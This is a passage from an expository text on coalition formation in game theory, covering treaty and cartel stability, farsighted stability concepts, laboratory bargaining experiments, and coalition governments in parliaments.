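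To apply it to the treaty, we can start with small groups of countries. We can leave out the efforts of countries elsewhere because they add the same amount to every payoff.

1. Two countries stay together, because each gets 2 with the other and 1.5 apart.
2. Three countries also stay together. Each gets 4.5, and a country that left would get 4.5 too, because the other two would stay together.
3. Four countries do not. Each gets 8, but a country that left would get 9.5 because the other three would stay together.
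4. Five countries each get 12.5. A country that left would face four others with no stable agreement. If it expects the worst, which is that they all separate, it would get 4.5, so it stays.

By the same reasoning, eight countries stay together, but six, seven and nine do not. Two countries can therefore leave a treaty of ten together and count on the other eight to cooperate. Each of the two would get 4 + 64 − 2 = 66, which is more than it gets in the full treaty, so the full treaty fails. It also fails if quitters expect the best possible outcome when the remaining countries have no stable agreement, because a lone quitter would then hope for 81.5.

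Real firms and governments may be unable to reason this far. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos assume that a departing group gives each possible grouping of the outsiders some probability, with more profitable groupings more likely. In the three-firm Cournot market, a firm that thought the other two equally likely to stay together or split would expect a profit of about 12.5 from leaving, slightly more than the 12 it gets in the cartel. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, they found that the core is empty for markets of three to eleven firms and non-empty for twelve or more. With many firms, a departing firm expects to face so many competitors that even a small share of the monopoly profit is better than leaving.

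### Players who look ahead

A firm that stays in the cartel because it foresees the pair's split is looking more than one move ahead. Most stability concepts for games without externalities do not allow for this. An allocation x can belong to a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set even though some coalition would gain by replacing it with y, because another allocation z in the set would then replace y. John Harsanyi objected in 1974 that the coalition might prefer z to x and so have a reason to propose y just to bring about z.

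Licheng Xue gave an example in 1998. Two players are in state a, which gives each of them 1. Player 1 can move to state b, which gives them nothing, and player 2 can move from b to state c, which gives them 10 each. The core contains c, and it also contains a because player 1 would lose by moving to b if nothing else happened. These two states together form the only stable set. But player 1 can see that player 2 would move from b to c, so a sensible player 1 would leave a.

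Theorists model this with a *farsighted objection*, a chain of moves by one or more coalitions. Each coalition that moves must prefer the end of the chain to the state it moves from, though it may be worse off in between. A *farsighted stable set* is a stable set defined with farsighted objections instead of ordinary ones. In Xue's example, this set contains only c.

Harsanyi's version allowed a coalition to decide how the players outside it share their payoffs, a flaw that Ray and Vohra (2013) set out to correct in *The Farsighted Stable Set*. In one of their examples, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 6 together, any two of them earn 2, and player 4 adds nothing to any coalition. The allocation (2, 2, 2, 0) is in the core, yet player 4 can start the following chain.

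1. Player 4 changes the allocation to (6, 0, 0, 0).
2. Player 2, who now has nothing, changes it to (0, 0, 0, 6).
3. Players 1 and 2, who now have nothing, take 1 each and leave player 4 with 4.

Player 4 ends up with 4 only because it could take everything from players 2 and 3 and give it to player 1.

Ray and Vohra therefore require each coalition to divide its own worth. With this change, farsighted stability leads back to the core in many games. In the 90–70–50 game, for example, (60, 40, 20) is a farsighted stable set by itself. Suppose the firms have agreed on 40 each. A can leave, expecting to end up with 60. B and C then have only 50 to share, which is less than the 60 they would get together at (60, 40, 20), so at least one of them gains by leaving too. All three are then alone and earning nothing, so they are willing to agree on (60, 40, 20).

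The same reasoning applies to every allocation that gives each pair more than it could earn on its own, such as (50, 45, 25). Each of these allocations is a farsighted stable set, so foresight does not determine which one the firms will choose.

### Agreements that foresee further splits

Ray and Vohra's *equilibrium binding agreements* apply foresight to games with externalities. Negotiations start with all the players in one coalition. Any group can leave to form its own coalition, and coalitions can split again, but nobody can join a group that has left. Members of a coalition can make binding agreements with one another, while each coalition does what is best for itself, given what the others do. A group that is thinking about leaving has to predict which coalitions will exist once all the splitting ends.

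The stable structures can be found by working backwards from the one in which everybody is alone. In the Cournot market, that structure is stable because no one can split any further. A pair and a lone firm are not stable, because a member of the pair gains by leaving. A firm that leaves the full cartel therefore expects the other two to split, which would give it a profit of 9. This is less than it earns in the cartel, so the full cartel is stable.

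Ray and Vohra calculated the outcomes for up to nine firms and found that full cooperation fails with five to eight firms but can survive with fewer firms or with nine. They found a similar pattern in an economy with a public good, which everyone enjoys regardless of who pays for it. A large group holds together when the smaller groups its members might form instead would themselves break up, so adding a player can either strengthen or destroy an agreement.

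They also proved that with three or more players, there are many games in which every binding agreement is inefficient. The loss comes from players who benefit from an agreement without joining it, whereas in the ringleader example it comes from avoiding an extra partner.

### Is foresight too optimistic?

A coalition can make a farsighted objection if some chain of moves would lead to an outcome it prefers, even if other players would probably move differently. To show why this matters, Ray and Vohra add a state d to Xue's example, so that player 2 can move from b to either c or d.

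| Payoffs at c | Payoffs at d | What player 2 chooses | Should player 1 leave a? | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (0, 20) | d | No | Leaves out a | Includes a |
| (10, 20) | (0, 10) | c | Yes | Leaves out a | Includes a |

The farsighted stable set leaves out a in both cases, because player 1 could hope to reach c. Leaving out a is wrong in the first case, where player 2 would choose d and leave player 1 with nothing.

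The *largest consistent set*, which Michael Chwe proposed in 1994, has the opposite flaw. It includes a state if every move away from it might lead to another state in the set where some member of the moving coalition is no better off. Player 1 then stays at a in both cases for fear of d, even when player 2 would clearly choose c.

The same doubt applies to equilibrium binding agreements, since Ray and Vohra assume that a departing group will get the outcome it prefers when several are possible. Their later work describes the negotiation in more detail, including who can move at each point, so player 1 can predict what player 2 will do instead of assuming the best or the worst. This gives the right answer in both cases above, but the outcome can depend on the negotiation protocol, as in other bargaining models.

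### When expectations about outsiders do not matter

Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, study players who rank whole coalition structures and consider only the immediate result of a move. A group that moves assumes that anyone it abandons will be alone and that all other coalitions will stay as they are.

Such games may have no stable structure, but Bonifacio and colleagues found a condition that guarantees one. All players must rank the same few structures above the rest, though they may order those few differently. If there is more than one such structure, then for any two of them, each must contain a coalition whose members all prefer that structure to the other. The core then consists of exactly these structures. In the simplest case, all players have the same favourite structure.

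Some models assume that players care first about their own coalition and consider how others are grouped only to choose between structures in which their own coalition is the same. Whether a departing group expects the best or the worst from outsiders, the game then has the same stable structures and the same cycles as it would if players ignored outsiders completely. Conditions that guarantee stability in hedonic games, such as the top-coalition property, therefore guarantee it here too.

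The result does not apply to the Cournot market or the treaty. A firm earns 12 in the full cartel and either 16 or 9 alone, depending on what the others do, so it cannot tell which is better without knowing what they will do. Expectations about outsiders matter little in a club whose members care only slightly about other clubs, but they are decisive when most of a player's payoff depends on what outsiders do.

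### Agreements that can be reopened

Whether a player gains by leaving also depends on whether the players can change their agreements later. Ray and Vohra compare three kinds of agreement in a small public-good game. If all three players cooperate, each gets 12. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the one who leaves gets 16 and the others get 7 each. If all three are separate, each gets 6. The remaining pair therefore does better by staying together, unlike the Cournot firms.

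If agreements are *irreversible*, one player leaves the group and gets 16, because the other two cannot bring it back and have no reason to separate. The three players get 30 in total, although they could get 36.

A *renegotiable* agreement lasts until everyone who signed it agrees to change it. With such agreements, the game can reach full cooperation in two ways. The pair may break up, accept 6 each for a while and then make a new deal in which all three get 12. If players expect this, nobody leaves in the first place. Or the pair may stay together and pay the lone player to return. Since full cooperation adds 6 to the total, the three could divide the 36 as 18 for the lone player and 9 for each of the others. This outcome is efficient in the end, but the player who left gets a larger share.

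If agreements expire after one period, a quitter gets 16 in the first period and 6 in the second, after which full cooperation returns. Staying gives 12 in each of the first two periods. A player with discount factor δ therefore stays if 12 + 12δ > 16 + 6δ, which means δ > 2/3.

Full cooperation can break down if the reward for leaving is slightly larger. If the lone player gets 19 instead of 16, leaving is profitable however patient the players are. The players then cycle endlessly from full cooperation to a lone player and a pair, then to complete separation, and back to full cooperation. Each player averages 9.67 per period, although each could have had 12.

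Renegotiation does not always lead to an efficient outcome either. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, players 1 and 2 have formed a partnership that pays them 5 each and leaves player 3 with nothing. If they dissolved it and everyone worked alone, all three would get 6. But players 2 and 3 would then form a partnership that pays them 10 each and leaves player 1 with nothing. Player 1 foresees this and refuses to dissolve the first partnership, so all three get less than they would by working alone.

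The players could escape this inefficient outcome if players 2 and 3 could credibly promise not to become partners, as a departing executive may agree not to join a rival firm. They could also pay player 1 a large sum in advance. Without externalities, renegotiation would eventually lead the players to an efficient outcome under fairly mild conditions.

### Testing the treaty game in a laboratory

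Dannenberg and colleagues tested the prediction that few players will cooperate. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in 2009 and put them in groups of ten, which played together for ten rounds. The game was the same as the ten-country treaty, with payoffs multiplied by 50. Each group played under one of five sets of rules:

- **No coalition:** each player chose how much to contribute.
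- **Full effort:** players could join a coalition whose members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition.
- **Half effort:** the same, but members had to contribute only half that amount.
- **Members choose a minimum:** each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal was binding on all members.
- **Everyone chooses a minimum:** the same, but all ten players had to take part.

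The table gives the average payoffs in the units of the treaty game, where each of the ten countries gets 9.5 without cooperation and 50 with full cooperation. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain of 40.5 the groups achieved.

| Rules | Coalition members | Average payoff | Share of possible gain | Share in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 18.1 | 21% | 12% |
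| Full effort | 3.5 | 19.2 | 24% | 20% |
| Half effort | 3.2 | 14.5 | 12% | 11% |
| Members choose a minimum | 5.1 | 21.2 | 29% | 24% |
| Everyone chooses a minimum | 10 | 28.4 | 47% | 58% |

With full effort, the coalitions were close to the predicted size of three. Over the ten rounds, they did little better than having no coalition, though their advantage was larger in the last five, after voluntary contributions had fallen.

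The half-effort coalitions were predicted to attract six members and raise the average payoff to 19.1. They attracted about three, who contributed less than they would have under the full-effort rule. The prediction that modest demands attract more members therefore failed, at least when the players could not influence the demands.

Coalitions grew when members could set the terms themselves. In theory, a member has no reason to propose less than the amount that is best for the coalition, because a low proposal can only reduce everyone's contributions. If members follow this logic, the coalition should again have three members. In practice, members contributed 83% of the best amount on average, and less in larger coalitions. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that players may have joined more readily because they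 could wait to commit to an amount until they saw how many others had joined.

The groups did best when everyone had to take part, since nobody could benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Even so, only some groups reached full cooperation, because one player who proposed a low minimum could hold back the other nine. Governments negotiating a treaty cannot force each other to take part. Dannenberg and colleagues point out that countries differ in wealth, costs and benefits, which may make a common minimum harder to agree on than it was for ten identical players.

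## What people do in bargaining experiments

In the treaty experiment, a player's payoff depended on what the outsiders did. Most coalition bargaining experiments avoid this by giving anyone left out a fixed amount, usually nothing, so a characteristic function describes the whole game. Experimenters can then check whether the grand coalition forms more often when the core is not empty, and whether people divide the gains as any theory predicts.

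### Ten games with free offers

The 90–70–50 and 100–90–70 games come from an experiment by Shinoda and Funaki, in which 360 students played ten games in groups of three. In every game, the three players could earn 120 together and nothing alone, and only the amounts that pairs could earn changed. Each group bargained by computer for up to five minutes. Anyone could propose a coalition and a division at any time, and all three players saw every offer. When all members of a proposed coalition accepted, it formed and the round ended. Nobody could accept an offer in its first 15 seconds, which gave a player who was about to be left out time to make a better one. Half the students could also send messages to their group.

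Each game was played by 120 groups. In the table, a game's name gives the worths of AB, AC and BC. The margin is 120 minus half the sum of those worths. The core is empty when the margin is negative and grows as the margin rises above zero.

| Game | Margin | Groups that formed the grand coalition | Groups that formed AB | Grand coalitions with a core allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120–100–90 | −35 | 19 | 62 | – |
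| 120–100–70 | −25 | 12 | 73 | – |
| 120–100–50 | −15 | 11 | 74 | – |
| 100–90–70 | −10 | 26 | 51 | – |
| 120–100–30 | −5 | 14 | 75 | – |
| 100–90–50 | 0 | 31 | 52 | 1 |
| 100–90–30 | 10 | 31 | 48 | 6 |
| 90–70–50 | 15 | 63 | 39 | 37 |
| 90–70–30 | 25 | 51 | 44 | 32 |
| 70–50–30 | 45 | 109 | 2 | 109 |

All three players reached an agreement in 14% of groups when the core was empty and in 48% when it was not. Shinoda and Funaki estimate that a non-empty core raised the probability of a grand coalition by 35 percentage points, controlling for chat and the order of the games. Chat raised it by about 14 points, and by about 16 more if the same three people stayed together for all ten rounds. People sent few messages, perhaps because they were busy making offers.

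Four of the five empty-core games are weak tests of whether people form the grand coalition, because A and B could earn the full 120 without C and had no reason to include C. The 100–90–70 game is a better test, since C adds 20 to the total. The grand coalition formed in 22% of those groups, about twice the rate in the other four games. Shinoda and Funaki ran two more games in which C adds to the total, with pairs worth 100–90–60 and 100–80–70, and only 5 of 40 groups formed the grand coalition. When the core was empty, people often left money unclaimed even if all three could have gained by sharing it.

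Many groups failed to form the grand coalition even when the core was non-empty. In four of the five games with a non-empty core, between 26% and 53% of groups formed the grand coalition. In the fifth, the 70–50–30 game, 91% did. That is the only one of the ten games in which an equal split among all three players is in the core. In the other nine, A and B can earn at least 45 each as a pair but only 40 each if all three share equally, so those games fail the average-worth condition from the bargaining models.

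### Large cores and fair-looking cores

The 70–50–30 game has both the largest core and the only core that contains an equal split, so we cannot tell from it which of the two made agreement easier. Leng's *An Experimental Implementation of the Core* used games that help separate these two features. In it, 630 students at Nanjing Audit University bargained in groups of three for 30 rounds. The three players could earn 150 together, and the games came in sets of two with equal margins but different pair worths.

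| Worths of AB, AC and BC | Margin | Grand coalition formed | Most equal division in the core | Average division when all three agreed, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140–100–90 | −15 | 14% | none | – |
| 140–120–70 | −15 | 7% | none | – |
| 130–90–80 | 0 | 43% | (70, 60, 20) | (67, 61, 22) |
| 130–110–60 | 0 | 25% | (90, 40, 20) | (85, 39, 26) |
| 130–80–60 | 15 | 76% | (65, 65, 20) | (70, 68, 12) |
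| 130–100–40 | 15 | 41% | (80, 50, 20) | (86, 44, 20) |
| 90–50–40 | 60 | 90% | (50, 50, 50) | (51, 51, 48) |
| 90–70–20 | 60 | 90% | (50, 50, 50) | (51, 50, 48) |

The grand coalition formed more often as the margin grew, from about 10% of groups to 90%. But at the same margin, it formed much more often if the core let A and B receive similar amounts. With a margin of 15, 76% of groups formed it in a game where the core let A and B receive equal amounts, compared with 41% in a game where every core division gave A at least 30 more than B.

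The Tokyo results fit the same pattern. In the 100–90–50 and 100–90–30 games, every core allocation gives A at least 40 more than B, and about a quarter of groups formed the grand coalition. In the 90–70–50 and 90–70–30 games, the core includes (45, 45, 30), and about half of groups formed it. This would also explain why the grand coalition was no more common in the 90–70–30 game than in the 90–70–50 game, despite the larger core. In matching markets, He and colleagues found something similar: outcomes were far more often stable when an equal split within pairs was in the core.

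When the core was small, Leng's groups formed the grand coalition more often as they gained experience. In one game, 41% of groups formed it overall and 56% in the second half of the experiment. In another, the rate was 76% overall and 85% in the second half.

Leng found that groups bargained fastest when the core was empty, even though every offer in such a game can be beaten by another, as in the 100–90–70 game. In the last 15 rounds, groups with an empty core finished in under 20 seconds on average. Groups took around 30 seconds when the core held a single allocation, and between 30 and 90 when it was larger. A pair needs only one person to say yes, so a quick deal can end the game before the excluded player finds a better offer. Groups with an empty core also earned less, about 75% of the 150 available, compared with about 93% for groups with the largest cores.

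### How people divide the gains

Shinoda and Funaki sorted their 367 grand coalitions by how each divided the payoff among the three players. Player A is the strongest in every game and player C the weakest.

| Division | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| All three equal | 148 |
| A and B equal, C less | 115 |
| A more than B, and B more than C | 73 |
| Any other | 31 |

Theories that measure each player's strength, such as the nucleolus and the Shapley value, predict the third type for these games, but it was less common than either of the first two. Equal splits were most frequent in the early rounds, and players became more aware of their different positions as they gained experience.

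How well the core describes these divisions depends on which games we count. In the five games with a core, 185 of 285 grand coalitions (65%) chose a core allocation. All 109 grand coalitions in the 70–50–30 game did so, but that game's core is large enough to include the equal split, which 69 of them chose. In the other four games, 76 of 176 grand coalitions (43%) chose a core allocation.

Shinoda and Funaki explain most of the remaining divisions with the *equal division core*, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. An allocation belongs to it if no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving and splitting its worth equally. Core allocations must also be stable against unequal splits, so the equal division core always contains the core and can be non-empty when the core is empty.

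In the 100–90–70 game, an equal split within a pair gives 50 each to A and B, 45 each to A and C, or 35 each to B and C. The allocation (50, 40, 30) passes the equal-split test because A would not gain from an equal split with either partner, and B already has more than the 35 it would get with C. It is not in the core, because A and B together get 90 and could instead divide 100 as 55 and 45, but someone would have to think of that unequal offer. An allocation of 40 each fails even the weaker equal-split test, since A and B would each gain 10 by splitting 100 equally.

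In the 90–70–50 game, 76% of the grand coalitions chose an allocation in the equal division core and 59% chose one in the core. The equal division core covers nearly half of all the ways to divide 120 in that game, while the core covers one sixteenth, so the core's hit rate is more impressive. The equal division core is useful in the 100–90–70 game, where the core is empty. It covers about 23% of the possible divisions there, and 16 of the 26 grand coalitions (62%) chose one of these.

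The equal division core also applies to pairs. An equal split between A and B is nearly always in it, and so were 95% of the divisions that A and B agreed on. When A paired with C, only about half of the divisions were in it. To win A away from B, C has to give A more than half of what A and B earn, and C often gave away too much. In the 100–90–70 game, for example, C might keep 30 after offering A 60, when an equal split with B would give C 35. Across all the games, Shinoda and Funaki count 145 divisions between A and C that an equal split between B and C would have beaten, and only 12 that an equal split between A and B would have. Players seem to have ignored the weakest pair, BC. No more than 48 of the 1,200 groups formed BC or failed to agree.

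### Two games against the theories

Bargaining models predict how often each coalition should form, so we can compare these predictions with the results for the two games. The table assumes very patient firms, each equally likely to make the first offer.

| Game | Source of the figures | All three | A and B | A and C | B and C, or no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–70–50 | Experiment | 53% | 33% | 12% | 3% |
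| | Model: whoever refuses proposes next | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| | Model: each proposer drawn at random | about 100% | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100–90–70 | Experiment | 22% | 43% | 32% | 4% |
| | Model: whoever refuses proposes next | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| | Model: each proposer drawn at random | 31% | 33% | 22% | 13% |

In the 90–70–50 game, the core correctly predicts the most common outcome, the grand coalition, and most of the divisions within it, but nearly half the groups did not form that coalition. The students could make and withdraw offers freely, as in Perry and Reny's model, where bargaining leads to the core. They failed to reach the core much more often than that model predicts, and their results lie between those of the two models in the table.

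In the 100–90–70 game, the model with random draws comes closest to the results. It correctly predicts that agreement among all three is possible but unusual and that A and B are the most likely pair, but it overestimates how often B and C pair up. The bargaining set's split of 60 for A and 30 for C is consistent with C's overpaying. The equal division core requires A to get between 50 and 55 in that pair, but A's share was in that range in only 9 of the 38 A–C pairs. Shinoda and Funaki nonetheless concluded that the bargaining set, the stable set, the nucleolus and the Shapley value did not explain their results as a whole.

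Leng's participants divided the gains more closely in line with the core. When all three agreed, each player's average payoff in the second half of the experiment was within 8 points of the most equal division in the core, in every game with a nonempty core. The nucleolus was a less accurate prediction. In the two games with a margin of 15, it gives (80, 60, 10) and (100, 40, 10), while the players averaged (70, 68, 12) and (86, 44, 20). These averages leave out the groups in which a pair formed, so they describe the terms on which all three players could agree, not a typical group's outcome.

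Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, also found more equality than the nucleolus predicts. They studied groups of three in which one player was a monopolist whom the other two needed. A stronger bargaining position raised a player's payoff, but only if leaving out one of the other two was a credible threat.

The nucleolus has the same feature. Suppose A earns the same amount with either B or C, all three earn 100 together, and B and C earn nothing without A. If a pair earns 30, the nucleolus gives everyone a third, because A would lose by dropping anyone. If a pair earns 60, A can threaten to leave out B or C, and the nucleolus becomes (60, 20, 20). Lu and Stancsics observed a change in the same direction but much less inequality than in the nucleolus, which they attribute partly to fairness.

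### Three identical players

A's advantage makes it hard to tell whether people excluded C because C was weak or because pairs are easier to form. Funaki and colleagues removed the advantage by letting any pair earn 260. All three players together earned 300 and a player alone earned nothing, so the core was empty. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition and a division, or passed the turn. If anyone refused, one of the other two players became the proposer. Participants played 20 rounds with changing partners.

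Pairs formed in 623 of 720 cases, or 87%. In the original version, where the excluded player got 0, the share of pairs rose from 60% in the first five rounds to 94% in the last five. A second version added 100 to everyone's payoff whatever happened, so the excluded player got 100. In theory this should make no difference, but pairs formed in 95% of cases, compared with 78% in the original version. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who still received something.

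Players refused opening offers to share among all three more often than opening offers to a pair. The refusal rates were 38% and 22% in the original version and 65% and 17% in the second.

Equal division also became the rule within pairs. In the original version, few pairs split equally in the first round, but over 80% did in the last. In the second version, every pair split equally in the last round. Equal splits are hard to reconcile with the proposer's advantage. Let m be the least a patient responder would accept. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer half the time and then keeps 260 − m. Otherwise the third player proposes and picks the refuser as partner half the time. So m = ½(260 − m) + ¼m, which gives m = 104 and leaves 156 for the proposer, whereas participants moved towards 130 each.

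The traditional stable set cannot explain the results because all its allocations divide the full 300. An allocation in the set, such as (140, 140, 20), always dominates a pair's equal split of 260. Funaki and colleagues change the theory in two ways. First, they assume that a three-person agreement has a cost, so all three players can object together only if they gain more than that cost. The grand coalition earns 40 more than a pair, so it cannot improve on a pair if the cost is at least 40. Second, they require an objecting coalition to form and divide its own worth. The first and third players therefore cannot object to (130, 130, 0) by claiming 140 and 20 and assuming that the second player will accept 140.

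With both changes, none of the three equal pairs loses to another allocation in the set. Each pair beats any division of the 300 that gives both of its members less than 130, which covers most of the possible divisions.

Funaki and colleagues kept the bargaining cost in their 2025 published version. It fits the higher refusal rate for offers to all three players, but the experiment did not measure it, and 40 is a large cost for a few more seconds of negotiation. It may also be unnecessary to explain why pairs form, since each member of an equal pair earns 130, while an equal three-way split gives each player 100. The repaired stable set is more convincing as an explanation of why the members of a pair divide their money equally.

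### What the rules change

The same ten games produced very different results under other rules. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, proposed that cooperation could develop through acts of acceptance, in which one player lets another act on their behalf. The players vote for one another until one of them becomes the agent for all three. The agent then divides the 120 however they choose, and the others cannot refuse.

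Nash simulated the agencies method with robot players, and Nagel, Nash and colleagues tried it with people in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*. Shinoda and Funaki report that nearly all their groups formed the grand coalition, and that more than half of these divided the payoff equally. In the Tokyo experiment, far fewer groups formed the grand coalition, and about two fifths of those divided the payoff equally.

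The agent, like the ringleader who keeps everything, has no reason to leave a partner out. The method does not explain why an agent would then share the money equally. But the groups and roles in this experiment stayed the same in every round, so the other players could punish a greedy agent later. Shinoda and Funaki also tried fixed groups, which raised the rate of full agreement only when the players could also chat. Some of these players used the chat to discuss their plans for later rounds.

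Strict bargaining rules do not always help. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) studies four-player games under two protocols designed to produce the grand coalition and payoffs that match the Shapley value on average. In one, players take turns announcing how much they want, and a coalition can form if its value covers its members' demands. The other is a version of Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol, in which a proposer makes an offer to all the other players. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with what they could earn alone and the others continue.

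A player's payoff in any one order of play can be far from their average across all orders. In an example with two left gloves and one right glove, each owned by a different player, the last player to make a demand gets nothing in theory, even if that player owns the only right glove. Players often refuse poor offers, and the strict rules don't let anyone improve the terms.

Chessa and colleagues therefore compared the two protocols with looser versions, in which people could make, change and withdraw their offers or demands for five to six minutes. The looser rules produced more grand coalitions overall. The increase was statistically significant in all four games for demands and in two for offers, though in some games only with chat or only without it. Players' first offers were less likely to lead to a grand coalition than under the strict rules, and the improvement came from later changes.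 In one group, three players made rival proposals that each favoured different people, until one of them suggested an equal split and everybody accepted. Proposals closer to an equal split were more likely to succeed.

In an earlier experiment with strict rules, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues found that people cooperated more when the protocol was based on offers, but that payoffs better matched the players' power when it was based on demands. With looser rules, it made little difference whether people made offers or demands. This suggests that some results from strictly organised experiments reflect the protocol more than how people bargain.

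In all these experiments, an agreement settles how the members will divide their earnings. *Too Big to Prevail* examines what happens when the members can reopen the division after the coalition has formed. A strong player could then demand a larger share than first agreed, so others have a reason not to partner with that player. The experiment confirmed that being too strong can leave a player worse off. The theories based on a characteristic function do not capture this effect, because in them better alternatives never hurt a player.

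### Agreements that last only seconds

Tremewan and Vanberg (2016), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let people change partners as often as they liked. Three players played a repeated majority game in which they could divide 12 points every second, and a division took effect for as long as any two of them supported it. The game ended once they had shared out 360 points, so time without an agreement did not reduce the total. The 72 participants each played 20 games in changing groups.

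| Division of the 12 points | Share of the time, last ten games | Average duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4–4 | 20% | 6.3 |
| 6–6–0 | 31% | 2.0 |
| Two players, unequal shares | 35% | 1.6 |
| Three players, unequal shares | 14% | 1.4 |

Pairs excluded the third player two thirds of the time, but an equal split among all three (4–4–4) lasted about three times as long as an equal split between two (6–6–0). Which theory looks right therefore depends on whether we measure how often a division occurs or how long it lasts. The stable set, the bargaining set and the nucleolus can all lead to 6–6–0 in this game, while the Shapley value gives 4–4–4.

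Players usually changed partners as the reasoning behind the core suggests. When a pair splitting 6–6–0 broke up, the excluded player most often made a deal with one of the two, and the one who switched often got more than 6. If the pair had split its points unequally, the excluded player most often teamed up with the one who had less, who could be won over with fewer points. Most offers and acceptances gave the player making them at least as much as they were getting at that moment.

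Some people also looked ahead. Players were less likely to leave for a better offer if their partner had previously turned down tempting offers. In a simple comparison, the chance of accepting fell by 7 percentage points for each offer the partner had declined. This loyalty resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard of behaviour. Among experienced players, the effect largely disappeared once Tremewan and Vanberg accounted for some people being less willing to switch. Models with stationary strategies rule out such loyalty, and these results suggest that the restriction matters most for beginners.

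Payoffs remained unequal despite the frequent changes. Every player finished with at least a quarter of the points in 45% of the games, while in 15% someone finished with less than a twelfth.

### Committees

Committees bargain over policies, and their members usually cannot pay one another. A policy is in the core of a committee if no majority prefers a different one. If five members want budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, then 30 is in the core, because the three members who want 30 or less would vote against any increase, and the three who want 30 or more would vote against any cut.

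With two issues, the core is usually empty. If three members' favourite policies form the corners of a triangle, then whatever the current policy, some two of them can move it closer to both their corners. A core exists only if the members' favourites are suitably balanced around one point.

In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran experiments in which small committees chose a point on a two-dimensional board by majority vote, and each member's pay depended on the point chosen. According to Tremewan and Vanberg, Fiorina and Plott imposed little beyond majority rule so that members could decide how to negotiate. When there was a core, the committees chose points close to it. Their choices also clustered when there was no core, which Fiorina and Plott could not explain.

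In a later version of the experiment by Jan Sauermann, committees made the decision repeatedly and their choices drifted away from the core, which weakened the earlier evidence for it. The core, as defined for a single vote, does not account for favours or compromises that members might exchange from one vote to the next.

Tremewan and Vanberg note that talkative and aggressive people did better in early face-to-face experiments. No theory of coalitions describes such influences, which is one reason most later researchers have used computers and anonymous groups.

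### What the laboratory leaves out

Nearly all these experiments used three players, though Chessa and colleagues used four. Even in such small games, participants often fail to form the coalitions that theory recommends. In 62 trials of a glove game played in an interactive simulation, people formed core coalitions about 42% of the time (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022, *Humans and the core partition*). It is unclear how these results carry over to groups of twenty or more, where people cannot examine every coalition and may need to negotiate through representatives. Dannenberg and colleagues used groups of ten in their public-good experiment, but participants could not bargain freely.

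The stakes were also small. In Shinoda and Funaki's experiment, a point was worth 3 yen, so A and B in the 90–70–50 game each gave up 15 yen, about 10 US cents, if they accepted an equal split among three instead of sharing 90 as a pair. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* describes an online experiment with 242 groups of three, whose members earned between £2.50 and £5.00. Larger sums might make people less generous to the weakest player, or more careful to avoid a deal that wastes much of the total. Tremewan and Vanberg offered 36 euros per group for one game chosen at random, and their participants still spent a fifth of the time sharing equally among three.

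The experimenters told participants in advance what every coalition was worth. Firms considering a joint project have to estimate what each partner would add, and they may disagree about it or hide what they know. In the matching markets of Agranov and colleagues, stable outcomes were much less common when participants had to discover what each partner was worth. Participants in bargaining experiments also did nothing to create the money they divided. People who have invested different amounts in a project may not see an equal split as the natural starting point, so the experiments could overstate how attractive equality is.

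## Governments, shared costs, treaties and cartels

To test the theories outside the laboratory, researchers must first work out what each coalition is worth. This is easiest for parliaments, where they can add up the seats.

### Governments

In the game of forming a government, the players are the parties in a parliament. If they care only about holding office, a coalition with a majority of the seats is worth 1 and any other coalition is worth 0. The core is then empty, as in the majority game, unless some party belongs to every majority. An empty core does not predict which government will form or how the partners will share the ministries.

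The political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962 that players who know all the relevant facts will form coalitions just large enough to win, because a surplus partner takes a share without adding anything. Such a coalition is *minimal winning*, meaning it would lose its majority if any member left. Some scholars read Riker more narrowly and expect the winning coalition with the fewest votes. In Kalai's parliament, where the parties have 12, 38 and 49 votes and a law needs 50, any two parties form a minimal winning coalition, but the parties with 12 and 38 form the smallest, with exactly 50 votes.

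Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, sorted 698 cabinets that took office in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021.

| Type of cabinet | Share of cabinets |
|---|---|
| Oversized coalition, with more parties than it needs | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| One party with a majority | 16.5% |
| One party without a majority | 13.4% |
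| Several parties without a majority | 10.5% |

Among cabinets other than single-party majorities, 37% were oversized, 34% were minimal winning and 29% were minority governments. Riker's prediction of minimal winning coalitions fails about two times in three, but it does better than chance. If five parties hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the seats, for example, only four of the 31 possible coalitions are minimal winning, while 12 are oversized and 15 lack a majority.

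The averages hide large differences between countries. Minimal winning coalitions made up almost 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany, but Improta found none in Malta, Spain or Switzerland. The averages also give more weight to countries whose governments fall often. France, Italy and Finland supply 205 of the 698 cabinets.

Riker could explain oversized coalitions by poor information, since a party leader who is unsure of some votes will want a few to spare. Minority governments are a bigger problem for the theory because a coalition without a majority should be worth nothing. They make sense if parties also care about policy. A party in the middle of the political spectrum can then govern alone, because its policy is in the core, like the middle budget in the committee example. Other parties may also want to avoid the blame for governing. Some promise their votes in return for policies,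 without taking any ministries. The Loop's *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability* describes research on 30 parliamentary countries, which found that minority cabinets with a public contract of this kind last as well as majority ones.

### Who gets the ministries

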